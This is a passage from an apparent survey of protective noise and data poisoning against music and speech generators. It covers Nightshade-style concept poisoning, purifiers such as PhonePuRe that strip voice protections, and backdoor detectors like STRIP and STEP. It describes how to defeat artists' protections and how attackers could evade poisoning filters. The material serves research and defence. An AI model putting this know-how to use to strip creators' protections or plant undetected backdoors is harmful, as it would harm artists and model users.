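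Detection can still leave the artist protected. If a developer discards every picture that contains Nightshade, the artist's work stays out of the model, and the *Nightshade* paper mentions this use. Removing the perturbation is worse for the artist because the developer can then train on the picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) warns that ordinary image-editing models now threaten protective perturbations in general, so imitators may not need a specialised tool.

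### When training starts from a finished model

Unlearnable examples have a different weakness, which is adversarial training, where the developer perturbs each photo during training to make it harder to classify. Researchers usually test unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, where guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network trained on photos with error-minimising noise classified only 13% of clean test photos correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 89%, compared with 90% for the same training on clean photos. A new kind of noise, optimised to withstand random changes, kept accuracy under adversarial training down to 32%.

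Developers can also weaken the noise without the extra computation of adversarial training by starting from a pretrained network, as they would do anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and fine-tuned them on unlearnable CIFAR-10 photos. With error-minimising noise, one common network reached 62% accuracy, compared with 84% on clean photos. With another kind of noise it reached 83%, so that noise gave almost no protection. A pretrained network already recognises useful shapes and textures, and it can lower its loss by using them instead of the noise.

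Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that a network's pretrained early layers counter error-minimising noise more than its later layers do. The noise held accuracy to 18% in a network trained from scratch. When they loaded pretrained parameters and kept the first two of the network's four blocks fixed, accuracy rose to 65%. Fixing the last two blocks instead gave 43%. They suggest that early layers trained on natural photos pass on what looks natural and filter out much of the rest.

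Both studies propose solutions. Li, Xu and their co-authors give each class its own noise and make it strong enough to override the content of the image. For example, they add the "ship" noise to photos of dogs and adjust it until the network classifies them as ships. In the published dataset, the ship noise appears only on correctly labeled ships, and the network learns to rely on it. With this noise, four pretrained networks reached between 14% and 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues instead shape the noise to resemble natural features, so that the early layers pass it on. They report that the noise still works when those layers are frozen.

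A third repair comes from a team that includes developers of HarmonyCloak. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression, resizing and adversarial training can all weaken noise added to pixels. The team's tool instead changes a compact code that describes the whole picture, then rebuilds the picture from it, perhaps with slightly softer lighting. A musical equivalent might alter a guitar's tone or the timing of a drum part. We can't tell whether musicians would accept such changes from a photographer's willingness to accept different lighting.

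It is unclear whether pretraining weakens error-minimising noise in music. The closest audio evidence suggests it does not, since WaveFuzz did more damage to fine-tuned models than to models trained from scratch, and SafeSpeech worked against text-to-speech models that developers fine-tune. But WaveFuzz distorts speech features instead of making them easier to predict, and SafeSpeech computes its noise on an already trained model. Even when a developer trains MusicGen's language model from scratch, every recording first passes through an already trained codec, which might filter noise much as the fixed early layers did.

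### Is there a shared encoder to aim at?

Protecting images with Glaze was easier because most imitators used Stable Diffusion, so an artist could compute the perturbation on the same encoder the imitator used. When the two encoders differed, artists still rated the protection successful more than 90% of the time. *Nightshade* reports success rates of 72% to 90% when the poisoner and the developer used different models.

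Music developers also share some encoders. MusicGen uses EnCodec and MusicLDM uses CLAP, both public encoders. Outsiders may not know which encoders Suno and Udio use, but the same was true of Scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service, and Glaze still worked on it in Shan and colleagues' tests.

The main difference is that MusicGen's codec rounds its encoding of the sound to discrete tokens, while Stable Diffusion's encoder doesn't round in this way. A weak perturbation may therefore not change MusicGen's tokens at all. Rounding also makes the perturbation harder to compute, because a tiny change to the sound usually changes no token and so gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. A poisoner can target the values before rounding instead, but rounding will erase some of the resulting changes. Latent diffusion models such as MusicLDM don't have this problem.

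Shan and colleagues also point out that an encoder built to reconstruct images is harder to mislead than a classifier, because it has to preserve far more detail. Music codecs are built for reconstruction too, so an attack's success against a genre classifier is weak evidence that it would work against MusicGen, which uses such a codec.

In experiments on voices, the noise from SongBsAb and SafeSpeech also worked on models other than the ones used to compute it. For music, the only evidence is Barnett and colleagues' small tests on already trained models and MusicShield's audio examples.

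### Will people accept the noise?

Shan and colleagues asked 1,156 artists whether they would post protected pictures on their own websites. At the strength used in the main tests, 92% were willing. A third would accept four times that strength, which left plainly visible marks. Many said they already put watermarks on their pictures or posted them at low resolution.

Musicians may be less willing than illustrators to accept degraded quality in their work. An illustrator can post a degraded picture to attract commissions and give the client a clean one, but a musician's published recording is often the product itself.

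The usual noise limit for unlearnable images, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, would be loose for audio. For a mid-grey pixel, the limit is about one sixteenth of its value, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about 24 dB. Eyes and ears differ too much for a direct comparison, but steady hiss at one sixteenth of the music's amplitude would be easy to hear in a quiet passage. Music can mask some noise, but a sparse piano piece hides less than a dense rock song and may therefore get less protection.

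Audio researchers have tested whether listeners tolerate the added noise mainly with voices, and the results are mixed. Listeners tolerated SongBsAb's noise better than SafeSpeech's. MusicShield's developers haven't published their listeners' scores. It would be simple and useful to ask musicians whether they would release the protected version of their music, as Shan and colleagues asked artists about their work.

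### Can a poisoner control enough examples of a concept?

Some musical concepts are probably as rare in music captions as dragons are in image captions. Suppose 0.04% of the 2,013,545 YouTube Music clips in Suno's file had captions that mention a banjo. That would be about 805 clips, and if Nightshade's 2% rule held for music, 16 poisoned clips would be enough. If 30% of the captions mentioned a guitar, the poisoner would need about 12,000 poisoned clips. Music captions reuse a fairly small set of words for instruments, moods and tempo, so the most useful words may be the hardest to attack.

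Instruments also overlap. A banjo usually plays with a guitar, a bass and a singer, and the caption may mention all of them. Nightshade kept its examples consistent by choosing captions that focus on one concept. For a banjo, that would favour solo recordings. A genre might be an easier target. The cruder version of the image attack worked better on styles than on objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture. A genre likewise affects the whole recording.

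Audio can also take longer to process than images. Nightshade needed about 94 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so 240 images would take a little over six hours. Poisonify would need more than eleven days on two processors for an album that yields 240 clips. SafeSpeech protects a speech sample in about four seconds, however, so audio isn't inherently slow to process.

Replacing captions with machine-written ones might not stop this attack. *Nightshade* tested this by replacing every caption with one from a captioning model, and the attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points because the model still described the poisoned dog photos as dogs. A music captioner would probably also recognise a perturbed banjo recording as a banjo. In that respect, altering the sound is a more promising attack on music generators than writing false captions, which the captioner would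 replace.

It isn't clear whether anyone has reproduced Nightshade's concept attack on a music generator. In the closest known experiments, Epple and colleagues added tones and Wen and colleagues put false captions in a reference database, but neither tested this attack. To reproduce it, researchers would perturb about 100 banjo clips so that their features resemble a flute's, keep the true captions, and fine-tune a generator on these clips and clean music. The reproduction would succeed if prompts for a banjo then produced a flute, and if using the same clips with random noise instead of the perturbation didn't have that effect.

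### Does the perturbation survive preprocessing?

JPEG and MP3 both save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, so either can remove a hidden perturbation. Perturbations that rely on masking are especially vulnerable to MP3 compression, because the encoder uses masking to determine what to discard. A stronger perturbation is more likely to survive but is also easier to hear.

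A song may go through several such steps. The streaming service compresses it, and the developer resamples it and cuts it into clips. A codec inside the generator then compresses it again. Developers can also use software to split a song into vocals, drums and other parts, which might remove some of the noise.

Surviving MP3 compression doesn't show that a music protection tool would survive slightly different processing, particularly if someone chose that processing to remove the protection. Glaze's developers tested their image protection tool against JPEG compression followed by upscaling, and artists still rated the protection successful over 85% of the time. When Hönig and colleagues replaced the JPEG step with random noise, most of the protection disappeared.

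Researchers have tested this condition in audio more than the others, though again mostly on voices. MP3 compression barely affected SpeechShield, but neural noise removal defeated SafeSpeech and AntiFake. In music, the AudioSeal watermark did not carry over into MusicGen's output, probably because the codec removed it.

### Image results and their nearest audio counterparts

The audio results below often measure something different from the image results, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

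| Question | Image result | Nearest audio result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can noise hide a style? | Shan and colleagues: successful in 93% of artists' ratings | SongBsAb: listeners heard a different singer in 97% of answers | No published measurements for the style of whole tracks |
| Can a few examples corrupt a word? | *Nightshade*: about 100 images per concept | Epple and colleagues: a tone in 43 clips had a slight effect on MusicGen's output | Unclear whether anyone has tried a concept attack on music |
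| Can an imitator get round the protection? | Hönig and colleagues: imitations preferred over 40% of the time, where 50% means no protection | Five noise-removal systems each defeated SafeSpeech and AntiFake | Voices only |
| Can a developer spot protected files? | Foerster and colleagues: 99.98% of Nightshade images detected | No direct counterpart established | Unclear whether LightShed's method works on music |
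| Does pretraining weaken unlearnable examples? | Li, Xu and colleagues: 62% accuracy despite the noise, 84% on clean photos | WaveFuzz: more damage in fine-tuning than in training from scratch | A different kind of noise, tested on speech |

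## Can protective noise be removed before training?

Compression, resampling and the music generator's own codec usually change a song before the model trains on it, and they may accidentally remove some of the protective noise. A developer who suspects that a song is protected can also try to remove the noise deliberately. For voice recordings, the most effective known method is to rebuild the audio with a generative model, but there is little evidence about how well this works on protected music.

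### Compression, resampling and filtering

An MP3 encoder splits music into frequency bands and rounds the values in each band, more coarsely where other sounds should mask the error. Suppose the encoder rounds to whole numbers and a perturbation adds 0.2. A value of 10 becomes 10.2, which rounds back to 10 and removes the perturbation. A value of 10.4 would have rounded to 10, but the perturbation raises it to 10.6, which rounds to 11, so the encoder turns a change of 0.2 into a change of 1. Compression therefore disrupts the pattern that the protection tool calculated, but it reliably erases the perturbation only where the values are so small that they all round to zero.

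In images, this disruption is enough to weaken unlearnable examples. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression raised the accuracy of models trained on protected pictures by 38% on average. Meerza and colleagues tested error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. The noise held a network to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 38% when they compressed the pictures as JPEGs and to 42% with WebP, though the noise still did considerable harm.

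For music, the closest evidence comes from attempts to remove watermarks. *Audio Pirates* (2026) scored the sound quality of the resulting audio on MUSHRA, a listening-test scale from 0 to 100. MP3 compression kept the score above 94 but left most of the watermarks in place. Shifting the pitch removed most of them but lowered the score to about 78. Adding random noise removed only some and lowered the score to about 25. Watermark designers expect people to compress files, so protective noise may survive MP3 compression less well than these watermarks did.

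Resampling and filtering remove ranges of frequencies. Converting a song to MusicLDM's 16,000 samples a second removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including much of the cymbals' brightness, but leaves any protective noise below that limit. A protection tool can keep its noise within the remaining range. In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) converted speech recordings to 16,000 samples a second before adding protective noise, so the same conversion would not remove any of it.

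### Passing through a neural codec

A neural codec changes a recording differently than MP3 does, because its decoder generates the sound again from a short code. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that neural codecs disrupted deepfake detectors more than conventional compression did. The codecs evidently alter subtle traces that the detectors rely on.

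More of a perturbation may survive when the codec uses more tables to describe each frame. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), which studies attacks on speech recognisers, explains that a codec with few tables may discard the perturbation but also makes the speech less faithful. A developer training a model like MusicGen accepts the loss of quality anyway, since all the model's training music passes through the codec.

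A musician could design the perturbation to survive codec compression. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) attacks language models that take sound as input. Ordinary perturbations failed after compression because the codec had removed the frequencies they depended on. The study's attack changes the continuous values that EnCodec produces before rounding, then repeatedly runs the resulting audio through a real codec to test it. Rounding gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so the attack calculates the gradient as if the codec had left the audio unchanged. Perturbations made this way survived compression. However, this is an evasion attack, which targets a model that has already been trained, so it is unclear whether a similar perturbation would hinder a generator's training.

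### Rebuilding the recording

Purification with a diffusion model begins by adding more noise. In the notation used earlier, a protected recording $x+\delta$ becomes

$$\alpha_t(x+\delta)+\sigma_t\varepsilon.$$

The random noise $\varepsilon$ has to be strong enough to drown out the perturbation $\delta$, which otherwise stays intact. The model then removes the noise step by step. Because it was trained on ordinary recordings, it tends to produce an ordinary recording, without the perturbation. But the noise also drowns out fine details of the voice, which the model has to guess, so too much noise makes different speakers sound alike.

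In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first systematic evaluation of how well purification defeats voice protection. They protected five sentences from each of 25 English speakers with AttackVC, AntiFake or VoiceGuard, which hides its noise with a masking model. They then tried to clone the voices with three text-to-speech systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise) and three voice-conversion systems (DiffVC, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC). All six clone a voice from a short sample without further training, so this study also tested evasion.

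Without protection, 739 of the 750 clones fooled at least one of two speaker-verification systems, and the researchers used these for the comparison. The table gives the percentage that still passed each verifier when the cloner used protected recordings. PhonePuRe is Fan and colleagues' new purifier.

| Purifier | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 16 | 11 / 11 | 4 / 4 |
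| WaveGuard | 16 / 11 | 32 / 22 | 26 / 13 |
| SpeakerGuard | 19 / 15 | 37 / 39 | 22 / 16 |
| DualPure | 4 / 1 | 12 / 9 | 11 / 12 |
| WavePurifier | 30 / 29 | 54 / 51 | 42 / 39 |
| AudioPure | 40 / 45 | 73 / 78 | 66 / 71 |
| PhonePuRe | 66 / 76 | 75 / 86 | 72 / 83 |

The averages for AttackVC and VoiceGuard leave out SeedVC because neither tool could protect against it even without purification. SeedVC uses features of the spectrum as well as a speaker vector, so changing the speaker vector wasn't enough. AntiFake was much weaker against OpenVoice and SeedVC, whose encoders it hadn't used to compute its noise. Between 33% and 46% of clones from these two models passed without any purification.

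WaveGuard and SpeakerGuard use simple operations such as filtering and compression. These helped only a little, probably because they can't separate the noise from the features that identify a speaker. The other purifiers reconstruct the speech, but one of them, DualPure, made cloning harder in several cases. It works from a spectrogram with only 32 frequency bands, which is enough to recognise a spoken command, but cloning systems usually need 80 or more.

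Even after processing with AudioPure, the best existing purifier, more than half of the clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings still failed verification. Fan and colleagues found that existing purifiers moved different speakers' vectors closer together and each recording's vector away from that of its clean original. The purified speech also sounded muffled. Speech recognition can still work on such audio because it only has to recover the words, but cloning has to reproduce the details that distinguish one person from another.

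### How phonemes helped

PhonePuRe adds a refinement stage to AudioPure's kind of purification. After one diffusion model removes most of the perturbation, a second is meant to restore the lost detail. Fan and colleagues trained the second model to recover clean recordings from purified versions of them. They didn't need protected recordings, because a cloning system processes purified speech in much the same way whether or not it was protected beforehand. Keeping a protection tool secret would therefore not stop this method.

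The refinement model also receives information about phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. Software aligns a transcript with the recording to find when each phoneme occurs. It then places the phoneme's average spectrogram from the training data at that point in time, which gives the model a rough picture of what the speech should look like. This works because the noise mainly disguises who is speaking and leaves the words clear.

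Adding refinement to the purification stage raised the share of clones that passed, across all the protections, from 60% to 71% for one verifier and from 65% to 82% for the other. Most of the gain didn't depend on phonemes, since the shares were still 70% and 79% without them. Refinement without the purification stage achieved only 35% and 37%. The full method also worked in a small test on Russian speech, although the researchers had trained it on English.

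In a listening test, 20 people made 800 comparisons between real and cloned speech. They more often judged that a clone sounded like the original speaker when it was made from speech purified by PhonePuRe than from speech cleaned by earlier methods. Software rated the naturalness of the PhonePuRe clones at 3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for clones made from clean recordings. These scores are for the clones, so they don't show whether the purified recordings sounded good enough to train a music generator.

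Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026) separately tested this purifier in *TTS-Guard*. It reduced AntiFake's success rate from 97% to 41% and SafeSpeech's from 95% to 49%. Yue and colleagues were promoting a different use of perturbations, in which the owner of a speech model uses an altered recording to identify stolen copies of it. Their own perturbation still worked 83% of the time after purification, so the purifier doesn't remove everything. But they computed it with full access to the model, which a musician wouldn't have.

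Fan and colleagues tried to make AttackVC's noise survive purification by including PhonePuRe in the noise calculation, using the same kind of approximate gradient as the codec attack. More than 80% of the purified clones still passed verification. The researchers acknowledge that attacks on image purifiers have done better and might work on speech if someone solved the memory problems. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes noise for images that remained effective after purification, but the noise's design assumes full access to the models involved.

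### Instrumental music has no phonemes

PhonePuRe can't be applied directly to a guitar solo, because there is no transcript to align and no small set of sounds whose average spectrograms would describe the piece. Notes can't easily replace phonemes, since the same note has a different spectrogram on a piano and a violin, and several instruments usually play at once. An average over all of them would give little information about what a particular recording should sound like.

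HarmonyCloak also targets the content, which the voice tools mostly leave alone. It is designed to stop a model from learning the melody, harmony and rhythm, so its noise might cause errors in software that transcribes the notes to guide the purifier. Singing does have phonemes, but SongBsAb is designed to disrupt the features that represent the lyrics, so a purifier that relied on those features could be misled. It might do better if it took the lyrics from a reliable source.

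However, most of the benefit of refinement came without phonemes, so their absence may not be much of an obstacle. A developer could use existing large collections of unprotected music to train a purification model, then train a refinement model to recover the originals from purified copies. The developer would also need to change other parts of the design, because PhonePuRe works at 16,000 samples a second and purifies speech in separate one-second pieces. Joining such pieces could cause audible faults in a long held note.

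Research on watermark removal provides some evidence that protective noise can be removed from music. A diffusion method in *Audio Pirates* removed all but one of the tested watermarks from music and kept a MUSHRA score of about 91, without using phonemes. *HarmonicAttack* (2025) reports that a different kind of network removed watermarks from speech and music almost in real time, with little loss of quality. But removing a watermark only requires making its detector fail, whereas a developer who removes protective noise must also be able to train a good model on the cleaned music.

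### Has anyone tested the music tools?

MusicShield's developers claim that its noise withstands MP3, AAC and OGG compression, equalisation and pitch shifting, but no independent test is known. The tool optimises its noise against these same changes, so the noise should at least survive them. A better test would clean the shielded music with a method the developers hadn't prepared for, such as purification by a diffusion model, and then compare generators trained on the original, shielded and cleaned versions.

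Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) observe that developers often test robustness claims for audio watermarks in isolation and against only a few kinds of attack. This is a reason for caution about similar claims for protective noise. MusicShield's project page doesn't specify which "adaptive countermeasures" its developers tried.

There is no known published attempt to remove HarmonyCloak's noise. The Actuaries Institute reports that HarmonyCloak's developers check whether the noise survives typical MP3 or AAC compression, but this wouldn't show whether the noise survives purification. Quiet passages can hide less noise than loud ones, so a model developer who cuts songs into clips might find the quiet clips easier to clean, or might not need to clean them at all.

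### A released song can't be updated

Even if no purifier works on music today, a developer can keep protected songs and wait for one that does. Hönig and colleagues described this disadvantage for artists, who have to act first. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) had already described it for people who post photos of themselves.

Fawkes and LowKey are tools meant to make facial-recognition systems misidentify people whose online photos contain protective noise. In a test against one ordinary system, they raised the error rate for a protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%. But newer systems recognised people despite the noise, even though nobody had designed them to resist it. Fawkes failed against MagFace, a system published less than a year after the tool's first release. LowKey still worked against MagFace, but failed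 against a system built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

Updating the protection didn't help with pictures already online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave half of a person's photos the original Fawkes noise and half the noise from a newer version. The newer noise worked perfectly against one system when all the photos had it, but when only half did, the error rate was only 6%. The system could identify the person from the older photos, whose noise didn't affect it.

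The argument applies to music too, because old recordings remain useful for training. Suppose that each new purifier had a 20% chance of defeating a song's protection, independently of the others. After ten purifiers, the chance that the protection had survived them all would be

$$(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

Real purifiers resemble one another, so their chances of success aren't independent, but the developer needs only one that works. Temporary protection could still be worthwhile for some musicians. If noise keeps a new style of music out of generators for two years, its creator may have earned most of what the music will ever earn by then. Temporary protection is worth less to someone who never wants a machine to imitate their work.

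### Is cleaning too expensive?

Cleaning a large music collection could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fan and colleagues timed their purifiers on one professional graphics processor. AudioPure took 0.15 seconds to clean each second of speech, and PhonePuRe took 1.4 seconds. Cleaning the 382,000 hours listed in Suno's code would therefore take about 58,000 processor-hours with AudioPure or 537,000 with PhonePuRe. If a processor cost a dollar an hour to rent, that would come to $58,000 or $537,000. Music at MusicGen's sampling rate has twice as many samples per second as the speech they tested, which might double the cost.

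That cost is high for a university laboratory but probably affordable for a company that trains commercial generators. The company could also clean only the protected songs if it could detect them. The loss of sound quality may be a better reason than cost not to clean a whole collection, since purification would also damage songs that never had any protective noise. A company with millions of unprotected songs might discard the protected ones instead, which is what many musicians want.

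The time needed to remove protective noise offers almost no protection against someone who wants to imitate one artist. At PhonePuRe's measured speed, removing the noise from a 41-minute album would take about an hour on one processor, or about two hours at the higher sampling rate. Poisonify would need far longer to protect the same album.

### Does it help that the noise varies?

Another reply is that a developer would need a different way to clean each song. New Atlas reports that HarmonyCloak tailors its noise to each piece of music, and CDM suggests that musicians could use various methods and update them. This would make it harder to subtract a fixed pattern, but purifiers such as AudioPure try to restore ordinary audio whatever noise was added, and PhonePuRe's refinement model was trained without any protected recordings.

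Varied noise could be more effective against a network trained to remove a particular tool's noise, as LightShed was for images. But the tool may still leave recognisable traces in every song, and a developer who can run it can make its own training examples. This may soon be easy for MusicShield, since Music Business Worldwide reports that clients of the distributor Symphonic can use the commercial version, ArtyShield, for free.

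Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could give each user a secret source of randomness, so that a network trained on one user's pictures would fail on another's. They say that designing such a tool is an open problem. The tool also would not stop a developer from waiting for a model unaffected by the noise.

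## How well can developers detect poisoned audio or repair a poisoned model?

Purification is worth doing only if a developer suspects that someone has altered the recordings, and nobody can listen to millions of songs to find out. A developer can instead check files before training, look for unusual examples during training, or test and repair the finished model. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from small speech models, and no known study has tested any of them on a poisoned music generator.

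### Checking files before training

The simplest measure is to record who supplied each file, where it came from and when. Once someone finds a poisoned song, the developer can use these records to remove everything else from the same account, but the records can't show that a song is poisoned. They also don't help much when musicians add protective noise to their own releases, because the authentic, official upload then contains the noise.

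A developer can also compare files with trusted copies. The cryptographic hashes described earlier reveal any change to a file, including harmless re-encoding. A more tolerant method is to find an older copy of the same recording, align the two and subtract one from the other. If someone has added a click, it remains after the subtraction. But compression and remastering also leave differences, and a new song has no older copy.

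Software can help find the older copy. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) describes CLEWS, which compares snippets of about 20 seconds to recognise different versions of a piece. Because CLEWS has to match recordings that differ in many ways, it would probably still match a perturbed copy to the older one.

A developer can use CLAP to score how well each caption fits its recording and reject the worst matches. This should catch a folk song captioned "metal", and it might catch some of the false captions in the attack by Wen and colleagues. The cut-off is hard to choose because even unpoisoned tracks fit their captions only loosely.

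A perturbed banjo recording with a true caption is harder to detect. The check catches it if the perturbation changes CLAP's encoding of the audio enough that it no longer matches the word "banjo". If the perturbation affects only the generator's own encoder, the CLAP score stays normal and the recording passes.

### Sorting spoken commands into clusters

False labels are easier to find when a developer can compare many similar recordings. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for this purpose on Speech Commands. Their version of the dataset has 85,511 training clips in twelve classes: ten for single commands, one for silence and background noise, and one for various other words.

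In the main test, the attacker took a tenth of the mixed class, added a quiet clap to the start of each clip, and relabelled the clips as "left". That made 5,407 poisoned clips, a poisoning rate of 6.3%. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time.

The filter works in four steps:

1. A network called DINO learns to represent the clips without using their labels. It consists of a "teacher" and a "student", which receive differently distorted versions of the same clip. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Clips that sound alike end up with similar vectors.
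2. A standard algorithm, K-means, divides the vectors into 1,000 clusters.
3. The filter finds the most common label in each cluster and discards every clip with a different label.
4. A second algorithm uses the remaining clips to find the directions in which the classes differ most. The filter then clusters the full dataset again along those directions and repeats the third step.

Suppose a cluster contains 80 clips of people saying "house", a word in the mixed class. Eight of the clips contain the clap and are labeled "left". Because the clap is quiet, they still sound much like the others. The filter removes these eight and keeps the other 72.

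In the main test, the filter removed 99.72% of the poisoned clips, leaving about 15. The attack then succeeded only 0.25% of the time, the same rate as when the researchers removed every poisoned clip. The filter also discarded 5.5% of the clean clips, or about 4,400, so nearly half of the clips it removed were clean. At a much lower poisoning rate, when the attacker altered a tenth of the clips of the word "no", or about 313, the filter still removed at least 99.68% of those clips.

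A filter has to remove almost all of the poison to be useful. Thebaud and colleagues also tried spectral signatures, a method from image research, which removed 70% of the poisoned clips and 43% of the clean ones. About 1,600 poisoned clips remained, and the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the clustering filter removed 97.56% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time with the 130 or so poisoned clips that remained.

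When the clap was five times as loud, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The loud clap probably made the clips resemble one another more than they resembled other recordings of the same words. They would then form their own clusters, where "left" was the most common label. An attacker who knows about the filter could defeat it by making the trigger louder, although people would be more likely to notice it.

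Clean-label poisoning would probably pass as well, since the filter looks for labels that don't fit. The filter would also need changes before it could work on a music generator's training data, because a caption such as "slow folk song with banjo and rain" isn't one of twelve classes, and two similar songs may have entirely different captions. A developer could compare genre or instrument tags instead, but no known study has tried this.

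### Ten thousand false alarms

Poisoned files may be much rarer in a scraped music collection than in these experiments. Suppose that 100 of a million files are poisoned, and that a filter catches 95% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It finds 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean files, or 9,999. The probability that a flagged file is poisoned is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.0094,$$

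which is less than 1%.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged files. Listening to them all would take about 570 hours at 3.4 minutes each, and people might not hear the poison. Discarding them all would remove only 1% of the music and leave five poisoned files, probably too few for most attacks. But if the developer banned everyone who uploaded a flagged file, about 99% of the bans would be mistaken.

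The developer also couldn't use the filter to determine whether the collection was poisoned at all. In a collection of a million clean files, the number of false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so an extra 95 flags wouldn't stand out.

Two filters with these error rates would do much better together if their mistakes were independent. Both would then flag about 90 poisoned files and 100 clean ones. In practice, the two filters would often flag the same unusual recordings.

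### Watching what the model learns

During training, the loss on poisoned clips may fall sooner than the loss on clean ones, because a repeated beep is usually easier to learn than a spoken word. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from image research, uses this difference to identify likely poison. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) mentions the method but doesn't test it, and notes that image defences still need validation on speech.

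In music, the method might also flag drum loops or held synthesiser notes, which are easy to predict. It might even flag songs protected with error-minimising noise, which is designed to give a low loss.

In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted seven different backdoors in a speaker-recognition model by poisoning 20% of its training data. Every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time despite standard data augmentation, which might be expected to disrupt a trigger. Because the poisoning rate was so high, the result is little evidence of whether augmentation would stop a weaker attack.

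*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) tries to disrupt poison more deliberately, by combining two kinds of noise. The developer optimises the first for each training image, making it strong while changing the network's output as little as possible. The second is random and changes at every training step, so it is hard for an attacker to prepare for. The method targets poison that people can't see. The optimised noise also worked on network designs other than the one used to compute it.

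No audio test of friendly noise is known. The method suits classifiers better than generators, because a classifier only has to give the right label despite the noise, while a music generator trained on noisy songs could learn to produce noisy songs.

### Testing recordings as they arrive

A developer who can't inspect the training data can still test the inputs people send to the finished model. STRIP, a method from image research, mixes each input with others and checks whether the model's answer changes. Mixing a clean recording of "stop" with recordings of other words should make the answer uncertain. But if the recording contains a trigger that makes the model answer "open", the model may keep giving that answer whatever the developer mixes in.

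STRIP measures this uncertainty by the average entropy of the model's answers. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ over $M$ possible words, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

If ten words have equal probabilities, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If "open" has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine words share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. A recording whose entropy stays below a chosen limit is suspicious.

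Xin and Lv adapted the method to speech by setting the strength of the added sound relative to the recording, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. They tested it on two collections of spoken words and two networks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were random noise, environmental noise and a 6,000-hertz tone, which they call ultrasonic although people can hear it.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean recordings, the method missed 0% to 1.5% of triggered recordings on the simpler network and 2.9% to 16.1% on the network with an attention layer. Flagging 5% of clean recordings instead reduced the highest miss rate to 10%.

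A false alarm makes a voice assistant ask people to repeat themselves, so Xin and Lv try to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the recording. They use a small network to select which parts of the spectrogram to silence. This reduced the attack success rate from about 98% or more to less than 10%, and the model then recognised between 61% and 95% of the words correctly. But they trained the small network using clean counterparts of the poisoned recordings, which a developer might not have.

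#### Triggers that mixing destroys

STRIP misses triggers that don't survive the mixing, such as an emotional tone of voice that may disappear when a second person speaks over it. Wang, Chen and their co-authors therefore mix each recording with other speech, as STRIP does, and also test it with changes that shouldn't affect the model's answer, such as added noise, echo or a slight change of speed. The model usually gives the same answer for a normal recording after these changes, but a fragile trigger may stop working, and the model then gives the correct answer.

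The detector STEP runs 26 altered copies of each recording through the model and needs only the model's final answers, not its probabilities. It learns from clean recordings how often the answers normally change, then flags recordings whose answers change at an unusual rate.

The table shows equal error rates for the speaker-recognition model, with false alarms as frequent as missed triggers.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
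|---|---|---|
| Environmental sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Guitar-style effects (JingleBack) | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 29.67% | 6.78% |
| Echo of a particular room | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average of all seven attacks | 13.54% | 4.54% |

STEP did less well when the researchers changed both the task and the network, with average error rates of 10.6% and 11.7% on spoken commands. They also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them on three phones. STEP flagged every recording that fooled the model, but the researchers reported no false-alarm rate for this test.

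Wang, Chen and their co-authors discuss an attacker who knows about STEP but don't test such an attack. They argue that a trigger strong enough to survive noise and echo would also survive mixing, which would let STEP detect it. An attacker might avoid detection by adding training examples of two kinds. Some could contain the trigger with added noise or echo and the false label, and others the trigger mixed with a second voice and the correct label. A model trained on both might learn to behave normally in STEP's tests.

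Speech recognisers that transcribe whole sentences pose another problem for STRIP. The attack in *GhostWord* changes one word in a sentence, so the paper applies STRIP to each word separately. In 30 poisoned recordings, the entropy at the trigger word was about the same as at ordinary words, so STRIP couldn't find the trigger.

These tests don't transfer easily to a text-to-music generator, because its input is a prompt and no single piece of music is the correct output. *PEPPER* (2025) tries to break backdoor triggers in text-to-image generators by rewriting the prompt. Replacing words with synonyms often wasn't enough, but longer, more detailed prompts weakened the backdoors. The paper also reports that even image generators have few defences, and that existing ones work poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

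### Repairing the model

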